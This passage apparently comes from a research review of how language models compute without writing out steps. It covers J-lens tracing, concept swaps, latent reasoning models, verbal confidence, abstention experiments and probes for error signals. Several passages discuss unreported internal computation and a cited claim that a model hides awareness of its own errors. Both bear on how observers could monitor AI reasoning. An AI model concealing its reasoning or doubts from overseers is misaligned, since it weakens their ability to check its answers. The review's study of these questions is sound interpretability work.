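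Each token has its own direction in the activations, which the researchers call its J-lens vector. Only about 25 of these vectors are active in a typical activation. The *J-space* is the set of activations you get by adding positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors. An activation's J-space component is the closest match to it in that set. These components account for no more than 10% of the variation in activations.

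The researchers used the J-lens to find the traces of 21, 42 and 49 when Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. They number the layers from 0 to 100 whatever the model's real depth. All three values are absent for about the first third of the network and then start to climb the ranking. They separate around layer 71, with 21 reaching the top first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Using activation patching, the researchers also found that the same depths affected the answer.

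A model can do this kind of work while writing about something else. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in later layers, "seven" in layers above those, and the rest of "crookedly" in the last few layers.

### Swapping a step and removing it

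To test whether the model uses the steps that the lens shows, the researchers swapped one concept for another. For "spider" and "ant", they measured how much of each J-lens vector the activation contained, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else alone:

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the two vectors, c contains the two amounts, and σ swaps the amounts. This swap changed the answer from 8 legs to 6. The researchers then tried it on 50 questions that required two facts, replacing the unspoken fact with a randomly chosen one. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

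These results would be misleading if the vector for "spider" already contained some of "8", because swapping in "ant" would then also swap in some of "6". In that case, swapping the intermediate concepts and swapping the answers should work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is good evidence that the model found the animal before it found the number of legs.

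The researchers also built a vector for each unspoken fact without using the J-lens, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the vector's variation, worked in only 28%, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from putting the concept back into J-space. J-space also mostly determines what models say when asked to report an injected concept. So in these tasks, models reason largely with content that they could put into words.

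In another experiment, the researchers removed J-space content from Sonnet 4.5 by deleting the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, except those for tokens that the model was already likely to write next. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-fact questions fell almost to zero. The model did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, classifying the sentiment of a text and finding answers in a passage, but much worse at translation, analogies and summaries.

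Removal hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems much more when it had to answer directly than when it wrote out its steps. The researchers explain this by saying that a model can write down results it would otherwise have to hold in J-space. But answering directly is also harder for the model, so damage of any kind might hurt it more. This alternative explanation doesn't apply to the swaps, because they change the answer to a specific new one that can be predicted.

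Some silent computation doesn't depend on J-space. When the researchers asked a model to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties didn't affect the line breaks. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared. The model said 46, and the same change made it say 65. The model also still noticed a French sentence in a Spanish passage after the researchers swapped the language in J-space. A model may therefore use information that isn't in a reportable form until someone asks for it.

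The J-lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. The researchers can't rule out that those layers hold reportable content that the lens misses. Number words gave poor results in a test that also swapped countries, months and animals across many kinds of question. The model may compute with small numbers outside J-space, or the lens may find the wrong directions for them. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) argues that most of the useful signal in the averaged Jacobian comes from a limited set of position pairs and treats the rest as noise. It proposes building the lens from only the strongest pairs.

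In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside researcher commissioned by Anthropic accepts that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory. The reviewer takes no position on how closely this resembles the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious access in people. The reviewer's team repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the results on translation between languages but not those on arithmetic or planning rhymes, possibly because of their own errors or because the model was weaker. On questions that required combining two facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate fact.

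That last result allows a simpler explanation. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital and get Paris in one step, instead of first finding France and then looking up its capital. The reviewer thinks the facts Qwen knew were too easy and included many pairs like France and Paris. In Anthropic's models, the difference in depth between the two swaps counts against the one-step explanation.

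Models from other developers also carry out arithmetic steps internally. Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 on sums of two recalled numbers. With a J-lens, they found both numbers and their total at the same layers and positions as with the logit lens.

### How silent work fails

Llama 3 8B's failures to combine facts that it knew were more common when a question needed three or four facts than when it needed two. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-J 6B, an older model. Of the questions whose every component a model could answer, it got these shares wrong:

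| Facts to combine | GPT-J 6B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 41% |
| 3 | 73% | 59% |
| 4 | 81% | 59% |

The researchers decoded the activations on the failed questions and found two weaknesses. Facts needed later in the chain were harder to find in the early layers, so the model had recalled them less well from the full question than from the separate questions. In the deeper layers, the right answer often didn't stand out from the intermediate facts, even when it was present. This second weakness resembles DeepSeek V3's failures to add atomic numbers it had recalled.

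The network can also start a step too late. Suppose it has to identify France and then look up the capital. It looks up facts in particular layers and can't return to earlier layers during a single pass. If it identifies France only after the layers that could supply the capital, it gets the answer wrong even though it has stored both facts. Brauer and colleagues describe work by Biran and colleagues, who copied activations from later layers into earlier ones to give the network another chance at the remaining step. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. Liu and colleagues point out that copying might also work by strengthening weak recall in the early layers, so the result doesn't prove that a late start caused the errors.

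A model can sometimes reach the right answer through a shortcut, without working out the intermediate facts. Models sometimes correctly answer a question that combines several facts but get one of those facts wrong when asked about it alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that the wording of the whole question can trigger the final answer directly. On four-fact questions that Llama 3 got right, the final answer first became decodable at layer 4.2 on average, at the last token of the question. The first intermediate fact became decodable later, at layer 5.6, at the token naming the question's subject. Disrupting the early activations at the last few tokens harmed GPT-J's answers more than Llama 3's, so GPT-J, the weaker model, probably relied more on such shortcuts.

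Sahoo and colleagues report that 8.8% of a mathematics model's answers were "silent failures", or confident but wrong. They counted an answer as confident if the activations were similar across two runs, and didn't ask the model for its confidence or use its token probabilities. Two passes over the same text give the same activations apart from tiny rounding differences, so a larger difference probably means that the runs produced different text. Their "implicit" condition was also ordinary generation, which doesn't by itself stop a mathematics model from writing down its steps.

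The paper's counts show that this kind of confidence had little to do with being right. Of 500 answers, 100 had stable activations, and 56 of those (56%) were correct. Of the 400 with unstable activations, 249 (62%) were correct. Stability separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.48, slightly worse than guessing (0.5).

Two other results point to faults in the method. The researchers count sudden jumps in activation size, but they treat the largest quarter of the changes between layers as the jumps, so the count is seven for every problem and for both models they compared. They also report that their overall score for sound reasoning averaged 0.79 for right answers and 0.56 for wrong ones, but correlated negatively with being right. If the averages are correct, the correlation has to be positive. The 8.8% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often silent computation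 fails.

### Models built to reason without words

Some experimental models reason silently by design. At the end of a pass, they feed the final activation back in as the next input instead of picking a token. This lets them take more steps in sequence than a single pass allows, without writing anything. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two such designs, Coconut and CODI, in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* They trained small versions of each, based on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, with six unwritten steps.

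When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut out all the unwritten steps, the models almost always gave the same answers on two sets of logic problems. Their good results on these problems seem to have come from training rather than silent reasoning. On school arithmetic, the models did need at least some of the steps, so the researchers looked for the calculations inside those steps.

One problem asks how long Carmen spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The researchers decoded tokens from the model's activations and found the expected steps, 30, 40 and 70, in order among the top tokens. Across the four models, they found a complete correct solution in 65% to 93% of the problems the model got right and in 24% to 36% of those it got wrong. The search was fairly generous, since it accepted any number among the top ten tokens and allowed numbers from the question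 as inputs. But when they searched for five solutions taken from other problems, they found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases.

When a model fails a problem, its silent computation can still contain the steps of the correct solution alongside those of an incorrect one. In these cases, the incorrect solution was present more strongly, and the model went wrong by acting on it.

Looking for the correct solution also requires knowing it in advance. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore tried to work out a model's steps from its activations alone. They guessed a calculation that could explain each decoded number, then changed one of its inputs in the question and checked whether the decoded number changed to match. If a model seemed to be computing 3 × 10, for example, changing the 3 to a 4 should turn 30 into 40. They made three such changes for each step. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they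 could confirm a full chain of steps in 93% of right answers when they required at least one successful change per step, and in 67% when they required all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers.

An outside observer could therefore treat a missing or unverifiable chain of steps as a warning that the answer may be wrong. It's less clear whether this would work for other models that reason silently. Both designs were trained on worked solutions, which may have led them to keep their steps in a readable form, and the Llama version of Coconut had far fewer verifiable chains than the GPT-2 version.

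## Does a model's confidence follow its silent successes and failures?

A model's confidence loosely follows its silent successes and failures. When a model can't write out its reasoning, its stated confidence often separates right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. If it can choose whether to answer, its confidence affects the choice, but it still gives many wrong answers and withholds many right ones. Most of this evidence comes from questions about single facts, so it is more relevant to failed recall than to failed reasoning.

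### Confidence with and without written reasoning

*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) tested how much a model's verbal confidence depends on writing out reasoning first. It used DeepSeek R1-32B, a *reasoning model*, meaning one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The 270 questions came from five sets, some requiring only a fact and others several steps of reasoning. The model's verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 when it answered without a chain of thought and 0.88 when it answered after a long one.

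They also separated the immediate answers by type. The AUROC was 0.66 for recall and 0.59 for mathematics. The overall AUROC can be lower than both because it also includes comparisons between mathematical and factual answers, which the ratings may have ranked badly. The mathematics result is a rare direct measurement of how well verbal confidence follows silent calculation, and it is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. But each figure is based on only part of the 270 questions, so the difference between them may be due to chance. DeepSeek R1 was also trained to answer after a long chain of thought, so its confidence ratings may be unusually poor when it has to answer immediately.

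Podolak and Verma then had another model, GPT-4o mini, produce the ratings from the chains of thought. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek's useful ratings may therefore just summarise what it wrote, such as how many different answers it considered. However, GPT-4o mini might have used its own knowledge of the subject, so the close match doesn't prove that both models relied on the same features of the text.

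Reasoning models also tend to state their confidence better than ordinary chat models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Two of the sets required only recall. A chain of thought does little for accuracy on such questions, so a difference in confidence there is less likely to come from a difference in skill. The table shows some results for one of these two sets, TriviaQA. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so lower is better.

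| Model | Type | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Ordinary | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Reasoning | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| GLM-4 | Ordinary | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 |
| GLM-Z1 | Reasoning | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | Ordinary | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 |
| EXAONE Deep | Reasoning | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 |

The reasoning model was better calibrated in all three pairs, but only GLM-Z1 had a much higher AUROC than its counterpart. The other two reasoning models improved mainly by being less overconfident, and were hardly better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its answers in the top two of ten confidence bands.

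Qwen3 should provide the cleanest comparison because it has both a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode. However, the paper's main results give the same 16 figures for Qwen3's thinking mode as for QwQ, a different model. One set is probably a copying error, which would affect six of the 36 comparisons.

Written exploration could explain the results of both studies. Yoon and colleagues interrupted the chain of thought of R1-Distill-Qwen, the model that Podolak and Verma tested, at successive points and asked for an answer and a confidence rating each time. On one question about ancient Athens, it always answered Cleisthenes, but its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact and fell when it considered Pericles. The reasoning models generally became better calibrated as their chains grew, while the ordinary models showed no such trend. Removing exploration and backtracking from the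 chains worsened calibration. Ordinary models improved when they saw examples of this kind of reasoning, but instructions to reason about confidence helped only a little.

The ordinary models in this study also reasoned in writing, so it compares two kinds of chain of thought and doesn't measure how accurate either kind of model's confidence is after silent work. More written reasoning doesn't always make confidence more accurate. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that small models trained on examples of written reasoning were often worse calibrated on factual questions than ordinary chat models. The loss was smaller in models that had also gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

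Even if writing improves a rating, the model may already have had some information about its answer. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, the information behind a rating forms while the model is answering, before any request for a rating appears. Linear probes on a model's activations can also often predict correctness better than the model's own ratings do. DeepSeek's low AUROC without a chain of thought could therefore mean that it had little information about its errors or that its ratings reflected that information poorly.

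Written reasoning can also make a model appear to know its own abilities. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve each of a set of problems. On mathematics, the reasoning models seemed to judge this better than the others, but they did so by trying to solve the problem in their chain of thought before replying. Outside mathematics, the models' confidence mostly followed a shared sense of difficulty. Moran and Whiting also gave a simple classifier surface features of the text in which a model considered its confidence. On three of the six benchmarks, the classifier predicted success better than the model's own yes-or-no answer.

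### Answering or delegating

A language model is trained on many examples of people expressing doubt, so it can produce a plausible confidence rating by imitating them. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, instead tested whether models act on their confidence. In the *Delegate Game*, a model either answers a question or passes it to a simulated teammate, with the goal of maximising the team's correct answers.

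Before the game, each model took a baseline test of all the questions. The game prompt began with 50 other questions, with the model's answers and a note of which ones the teammate got right. The prompt didn't show which ones the model got right. The model could therefore estimate its teammate's ability, but had to judge its own chances on each new question.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and its teammate gets 60% right, whatever the question. If the model delegates everything, the team scores 60. If it answers only the questions it knows, the team scores 50 plus 60% of the other 50, which is 80. Of the 17 models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its teammate scored higher together than either would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

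A low team score can also come from a general reluctance to delegate, so Ackerman's main measure was the correlation between answering a question correctly on the baseline test and choosing to answer it in the game. He controlled for visible features of the question that could explain this correlation, including topic, length, human difficulty rating, and proportion of non-alphabetic characters. For models that gave token probabilities, he also controlled for each model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

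Many models still showed a significant correlation, but it never exceeded 0.3, which accounts for 9% of the variation in decisions. Correctness is only a rough measure of confidence, because a model can be unsure and still be right. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the answer probabilities, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several options. The correlation with this measure was almost 0.5 for the best model.

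Some decisions to delegate followed misleading features of the questions. Several models delegated more often when a factual question asked for a number, although they did better than average on those questions. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher baseline accuracy. When the prompt allowed explanations, they were also unreliable. Claude Opus 4.1 gave its score on the opening questions as 22%, 64% and 36% in different replies, although it had no record of that score.

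Ackerman tested models on difficult factual questions and on graduate-level science questions that require reasoning. In the later paper, how well models judged themselves did not differ significantly between factual and reasoning questions (P = 0.32) or between multiple-choice and short-answer formats (P = 0.08). An earlier report on the game, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, had suggested that models judge themselves better on reasoning. Eight of 11 models were more accurate on the science questions they chose to answer than on the whole set, by more than chance would explain, while only two were on the factual questions. But the science questions were multiple choice, and the factual ones required short answers. When Ackerman made both versions of both sets, multiple choice helped several models on the factual questions, and short answers hurt them on the science questions.

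This is weak evidence that models monitor silent reasoning as well as they monitor recall. Models could write out their working in a short answer, and Grok 3 answered one physics question with a full calculation. The multiple-choice science questions are a better test because models had to reply with a single letter, although two of the Gemini models also ran in a thinking mode. These questions require specialist knowledge as well as several steps, so a model may have delegated because it lacked a fact. It also decided whether to delegate before answering, so it may have predicted failure from the question rather than detected a failure that had already happened.

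The format of the game could also produce a correlation without any monitoring. A model replied with either an answer or the letter for delegating, so a strong tendency towards one answer could make it less likely to delegate. Ackerman repeated the game with selected models, this time requiring them to decide whether to delegate before giving any answer. The effect was smaller, but it generally remained.

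He also tried a simpler *Pass Game*, in which a right answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, so a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above one half. The models' decisions in this game followed general difficulty more closely than in the Delegate Game. Direct confidence ratings also depended more on visible signs of difficulty, and in most cases were less closely related to the entropy of the model's answers. The Delegate Game therefore seems to be a better test than asking for a rating, though it gives only modest correlations.

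### Choosing not to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether confidence causes such decisions. Kumaran and colleagues ran a four-phase experiment using multiple-choice versions of factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. These questions required recall and almost no reasoning.

In the first phase, four models were asked to choose one of four options and reply with only its number. DeepSeek often wrote more, so its answers were not reliably silent. The researchers measured confidence by the probability each model gave its chosen option, corrected for overconfidence using other questions. In a separate pass, they showed each model its answer and asked for a verbal rating of its confidence.

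In the second phase, GPT-4o could abstain. The researchers told it that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly, and answered 13.4% incorrectly. A 10-percentage-point increase in its first-phase confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's topic, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, or how often GPT-4o got the question right when the researchers repeated it with the options shuffled.

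GPT-4o answered 63.7% of all the questions correctly in the first phase. In the second phase, when it could abstain, it answered just 43.4% of them, and its accuracy on those rose only to 69.1%. If it had known which of its first answers were right, it could have answered the same number of questions without error. GPT-4o used its confidence to decide when to abstain, but that confidence gave it limited information about which answers were right.

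The third phase was an intervention on Gemma 3 27B. The researchers chose 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and 25 on which the preference was weak. It had answered all 50 correctly. They subtracted the average activation for the second group from the average for the first, which gave a direction v, and added a multiple of it to the model's activations on new questions:

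h_new = h + αv

A positive α should raise confidence and a negative α should lower it. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without the intervention. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the abstention rate was 66.5% at the most negative α and 7.0% at the most positive. The questions were the same, so the change in activations must have caused the difference.

This is strong evidence that something in this direction controls abstention, but it may not be only confidence in the answer. The researchers built the direction from the gap between answering and abstaining, so it may include a tendency to choose the abstention option. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. But they measure the shift in confidence by how much more likely the best answer becomes relative to the abstention option. Because the model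 always picks the most probable option, this measure nearly determines whether it abstains.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. For GPT-4o, the researchers estimated the threshold T₅₀ at which the model would abstain half the time. Apart from a small adjustment for difficulty, the result was

T₅₀ = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

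If GPT-4o had followed the instruction exactly, T₅₀ would have equalled its confidence. But when its confidence was 80%, T₅₀ was about 46%, so it abstained about half the time at a threshold far below its confidence. Gemma had the opposite problem. With the original prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings, 13 of which made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of the questions when the threshold was 100%, and used the one that made it abstain most often. A model's failure to abstain may therefore reflect how it handles the instruction as well as how confident it is.

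In all four models, verbal ratings also helped to predict abstention, even after the researchers controlled for the answer probabilities, but they were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) uses this kind of result to argue that verbal confidence mainly expresses a model's readiness to stand by its answer. He had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence, then showed them their answers and asked whether to give each one to a user or abstain. On average, the ratings predicted this later decision better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher.

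That gap alone doesn't show that the ratings reflect anything beyond an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a rating of 60% and another 100 a rating of 80%, and both ratings are calibrated. If it abstains whenever its rating is below 70%, the ratings predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But 60 of the lower-rated answers are right and 20 of the higher-rated ones are wrong, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.62.

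Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that answer probabilities could predict. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the later decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about the same as guessing. Answer probabilities don't capture everything about correctness, but if the remainder added much information about it, this figure should have been above 0.5.

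Kumaran also avoided the main weakness of the earlier intervention. In Gemma 4 31B, he took a direction related to verbal confidence from activations that preceded any mention of abstaining. Adding this direction still changed how often the model later abstained. So verbal confidence and the decision to abstain seem to share an internal cause that is only partly related to whether the answer is right.

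### Questions that take several silent steps

Very few studies measure confidence on multi-step questions that the model has to answer immediately. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest. Its seven sets of questions included school mathematics, graduate-level science, and questions that combine several everyday facts. Each model first answered without a chain of thought. If its confidence was low, the researchers asked the question again and let the model reason in writing.

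They compared this method with choosing at random which questions get a chain of thought. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right immediately and 90 right with a chain of thought, including the original 50. If it can use a chain of thought on only 50 questions, choosing them at random gives 70 right answers on average. With a perfect confidence signal, it would use the chain of thought on the 50 questions it got wrong and correct 40 of them, for a total of 90.

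For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, verbal confidence often did worse than a random choice. The gap in probability between its two most likely tokens worked better. For Qwen3-32B, the best method was to show the model its answer, ask whether it was true, and read the probability it gave to "true". With its best signal, each model matched the accuracy of always reasoning in writing while using 30% to 40% fewer chains of thought. No signal worked consistently for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

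The benefits were small in mathematics and science. On the school mathematics problems, the immediate answers were so often wrong that there was little to gain from choosing among them. On the graduate-level science questions, a perfect signal would have helped more, but the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. Confidence can be lower on wrong answers and still do worse than a random choice of which questions to run again. This can happen if the model also gets the low-confidence questions wrong with written reasoning, because running them again then gains nothing.

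Models also don't reliably make this choice well. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Anthropic's models wrote less when their confidence was high, as we'd expect, but several open models wrote more.

Kumaran also used MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test that includes mathematics. The four models that answered without written reasoning got between 29% and 49% of the questions right. Yet one of them, Gemma 4 31B, rated its confidence at 100 on more than 98% of the questions when Kumaran asked for a number from 0 to 100. Ratings this uniform can't separate sound silent calculations from failed ones. Gemma 4's ratings varied more when it chose from verbal labels, so the uniformity was at least partly due to the numeric format.

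Apart from these two studies, only Podolak and Verma's study using mathematics questions and Ackerman's using multiple-choice science questions come close to testing confidence in silent reasoning. All four scored confidence only against final answers or later choices. None of them tested GPT-5.5, which got almost all of Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic right without writing any steps. The experiments that traced 21, 42 and 49 through Claude Opus 4.5 recorded its steps but not its confidence.

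## What inside the network signals an error?

A model's stated confidence is a weak guide to whether its silent computation worked. Either the network holds little information about its errors, or it holds more than its stated confidence reflects. To find out which, researchers have examined activations just after a model finishes an answer, and during written reasoning, where they can compare the activations with the text.

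### Where a confidence rating comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* compares two accounts. In one, the model computes its confidence only when asked, by looking back over the question and answer. In the other, it evaluates the answer automatically as it finishes writing, stores the result, and retrieves it if asked for a rating.

The researchers could separate these accounts because a token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own answer, followed by a line break and instructions to choose one of ten confidence labels, such as "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, after which the model gave its label. The activations at the line break can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. If they already contain the model's confidence, changing them should change the rating.

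The researchers first tried *steering*, the kind of intervention that changed how often Gemma abstained. They used the direction that separates high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the final colon also worked, but only at around layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect. We'd expect this order if the model stores its confidence at the line break and retrieves it at the colon.

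They then used activation patching on answers that the model had rated highly. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other trials, which removed the information identifying the answer, and the model's ratings fell to the lowest label. Restoring the original activation at the line break recovered part of the lost confidence, mostly at layer 25. Restoring the colon's activation recovered nearly all of it, but that is less informative because the model produces its rating directly from the colon's last layer.

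To test whether the line break affects the rating only by carrying information about the answer's content, the researchers moved line-break activations between unrelated questions. A highly rated answer got a lower rating when it received the activation from a poorly rated one, and the reverse swap raised the rating. Swaps between answers with similar ratings did not consistently raise or lower them. The activation therefore carries information about confidence that still affects the rating when moved to a different question.

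The last experiments blocked *attention*, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones. When the researchers stopped the colon from attending to the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, the same as when they blocked an irrelevant token. So the colon doesn't compute the rating directly from the question and answer. But blocking its attention to the line break had no effect either. The researchers suspected that the information was reaching the colon through the instructions, which had more than a hundred tokens, so they wrote a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Then, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed up to 21% of ratings. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with the effect six to eight layers earlier.

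Together, these experiments are strong evidence that Gemma stores information about an answer's quality, the *post-answer signal*, at the first token after the answer. The evidence that the rating comes mainly from this signal is weaker. About four in five ratings survived the blocking, and with the long prompt, the model could still have partly evaluated the answer while it processed the instructions. The paper describes storage as the dominant route but not the only one.

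The post-answer signal contains more than token log-probabilities. Six measures based on log-probabilities together explained 10.0% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the line-break activation at layer 40 explained 38.0%. Steering and patching at the token just before the answer, where the network produces the answer's first token, also had no effect on ratings. These results fit second-order confidence, in which a partly separate signal evaluates the answer.

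The researchers found that the line break played the same role in mathematics problems, in multiple-choice questions, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swapping also pointed to the line break, but removing the information there had little effect because the written reasoning also carried information about confidence.

### Which errors Gemma catches

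Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the same signal helps a model catch its errors. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions without explaining its answers and got 75.5% right. In a new prompt, the researchers showed the model each question with the answer it had given and asked whether that answer was correct, allowing only "Y" or "N". They then asked it for the correct answer.

Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Counting the first as hits and the second as false alarms gives a d′ of 1.67, so Gemma could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well. It still missed most of its errors because it leaned strongly towards answering "Y".

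The researchers then looked only at the wrong answers and tested what predicted which ones Gemma would catch. The answer's log-probability did no better than chance (AUROC 0.481). The verbal confidence Gemma had given earlier was a better predictor (AUROC 0.737). All these answers were wrong, so the difference can't be just because right answers tend to get higher ratings.

A linear probe on the line-break activation at layer 30 did much better. The paper's appendix compares the measures on several predictions:

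| What the measure had to predict | Answers | Log-probability | Verbal confidence | Combined baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Y" or "N", all answers | 7,223 | 0.665 | 0.800 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| "Y" or "N", wrong answers | 1,764 | 0.530 | 0.703 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a wrong answer would change | 1,764 | 0.508 | 0.657 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer would become right | 856 | 0.518 | 0.524 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

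The combined baseline includes log-probability and confidence. For all answers, it adds whether the first answer was right. For the last two predictions, it adds how strongly Gemma favoured "Y" over "N".

The paper gives more than one figure for some of these results. For wrong answers, the main text reports 0.481 for log-probability and 0.737 for verbal confidence, while the appendix reports 0.530 and 0.703. In both cases, log-probability is close to guessing and verbal confidence is clearly better. The probe scores 0.986 on all answers and either 0.958 or 0.892 on wrong answers only. The 0.958 probably comes from a probe fitted to wrong answers alone, and the 0.892, which appears in a chart, from one fitted to all answers. Even 0.892 is well above both figures for verbal confidence.

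The probe predicts whether Gemma will say "Y" or "N", not whether its answer is right. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly Gemma favoured one reply over the other, but only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. Gemma's verdict is therefore largely settled by the time it processes the line break, before the request to check appears. When Gemma endorses a wrong answer, the activation at the line break usually favours endorsement too, so the probe's AUROC of 0.958 is not evidence that the network detects errors it fails to report.

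Gemma showed some sign of doubt that it had not reported. When asked again, it changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just endorsed. The probe predicted these changes with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the other measures.

The probe also weakly predicted which errors Gemma could correct. Gemma changed 856 wrong answers, and about a third of them became right. The probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.614, while neither confidence nor the combined baseline predicted them. Gemma often wrote out reasoning in its second answers, which may explain some of these corrections and part of the rise in its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

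To test whether the signal affects the verdict, the researchers ran interventions on 1,000 questions. Hiding the answer's content reduced the model's sensitivity to errors (d′) from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line-break activation at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring activations at two later tokens had no effect, although probes could read the verdict there.

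But replacing Gemma's activation at the line break with an average hardly affected d′ at any layer. Doing the same to the answer's last token greatly reduced d′ in the early and middle layers. At layer 27, removing the information from the last token left a d′ of 0.82, and removing it from both positions left 0.31. The two positions seem to hold overlapping information, so the line break is a convenient place to read the evaluation, but the network also stores it elsewhere.

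Trivia questions mainly test recall, so the researchers also used a task that requires some inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They analysed only the neutral category, where Gemma often changed its answers. Its verdicts there were a poor guide to whether its answers were right, with a d′ of 0.53. Among the answers it endorsed, it was more confident on average in the wrong ones than in the right ones. The probe of the post-answer signal still predicted Gemma's verdicts well, with an AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.534 for verbal confidence.

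### Probes for errors in written reasoning

Some researchers have trained probes to predict correctness itself, mostly on written mathematical reasoning. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that read Qwen2.5-3B's activation at the end of a solution and predicted whether the answer was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence was a much weaker predictor, with an AUROC of 0.67. It averaged 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

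The size of this gap varies a lot. On new problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.85 for a small DeepSeek reasoning model. Even for Qwen2.5-3B, it was only 0.80 in a separate analysis of 89 solutions. In that analysis, a probe on the first step alone reached 0.79, while a classifier using the first step's words reached 0.59. The researchers conclude that the model hides what it knows, but the classifier only weighed individual words and could easily have missed other clues in the text.

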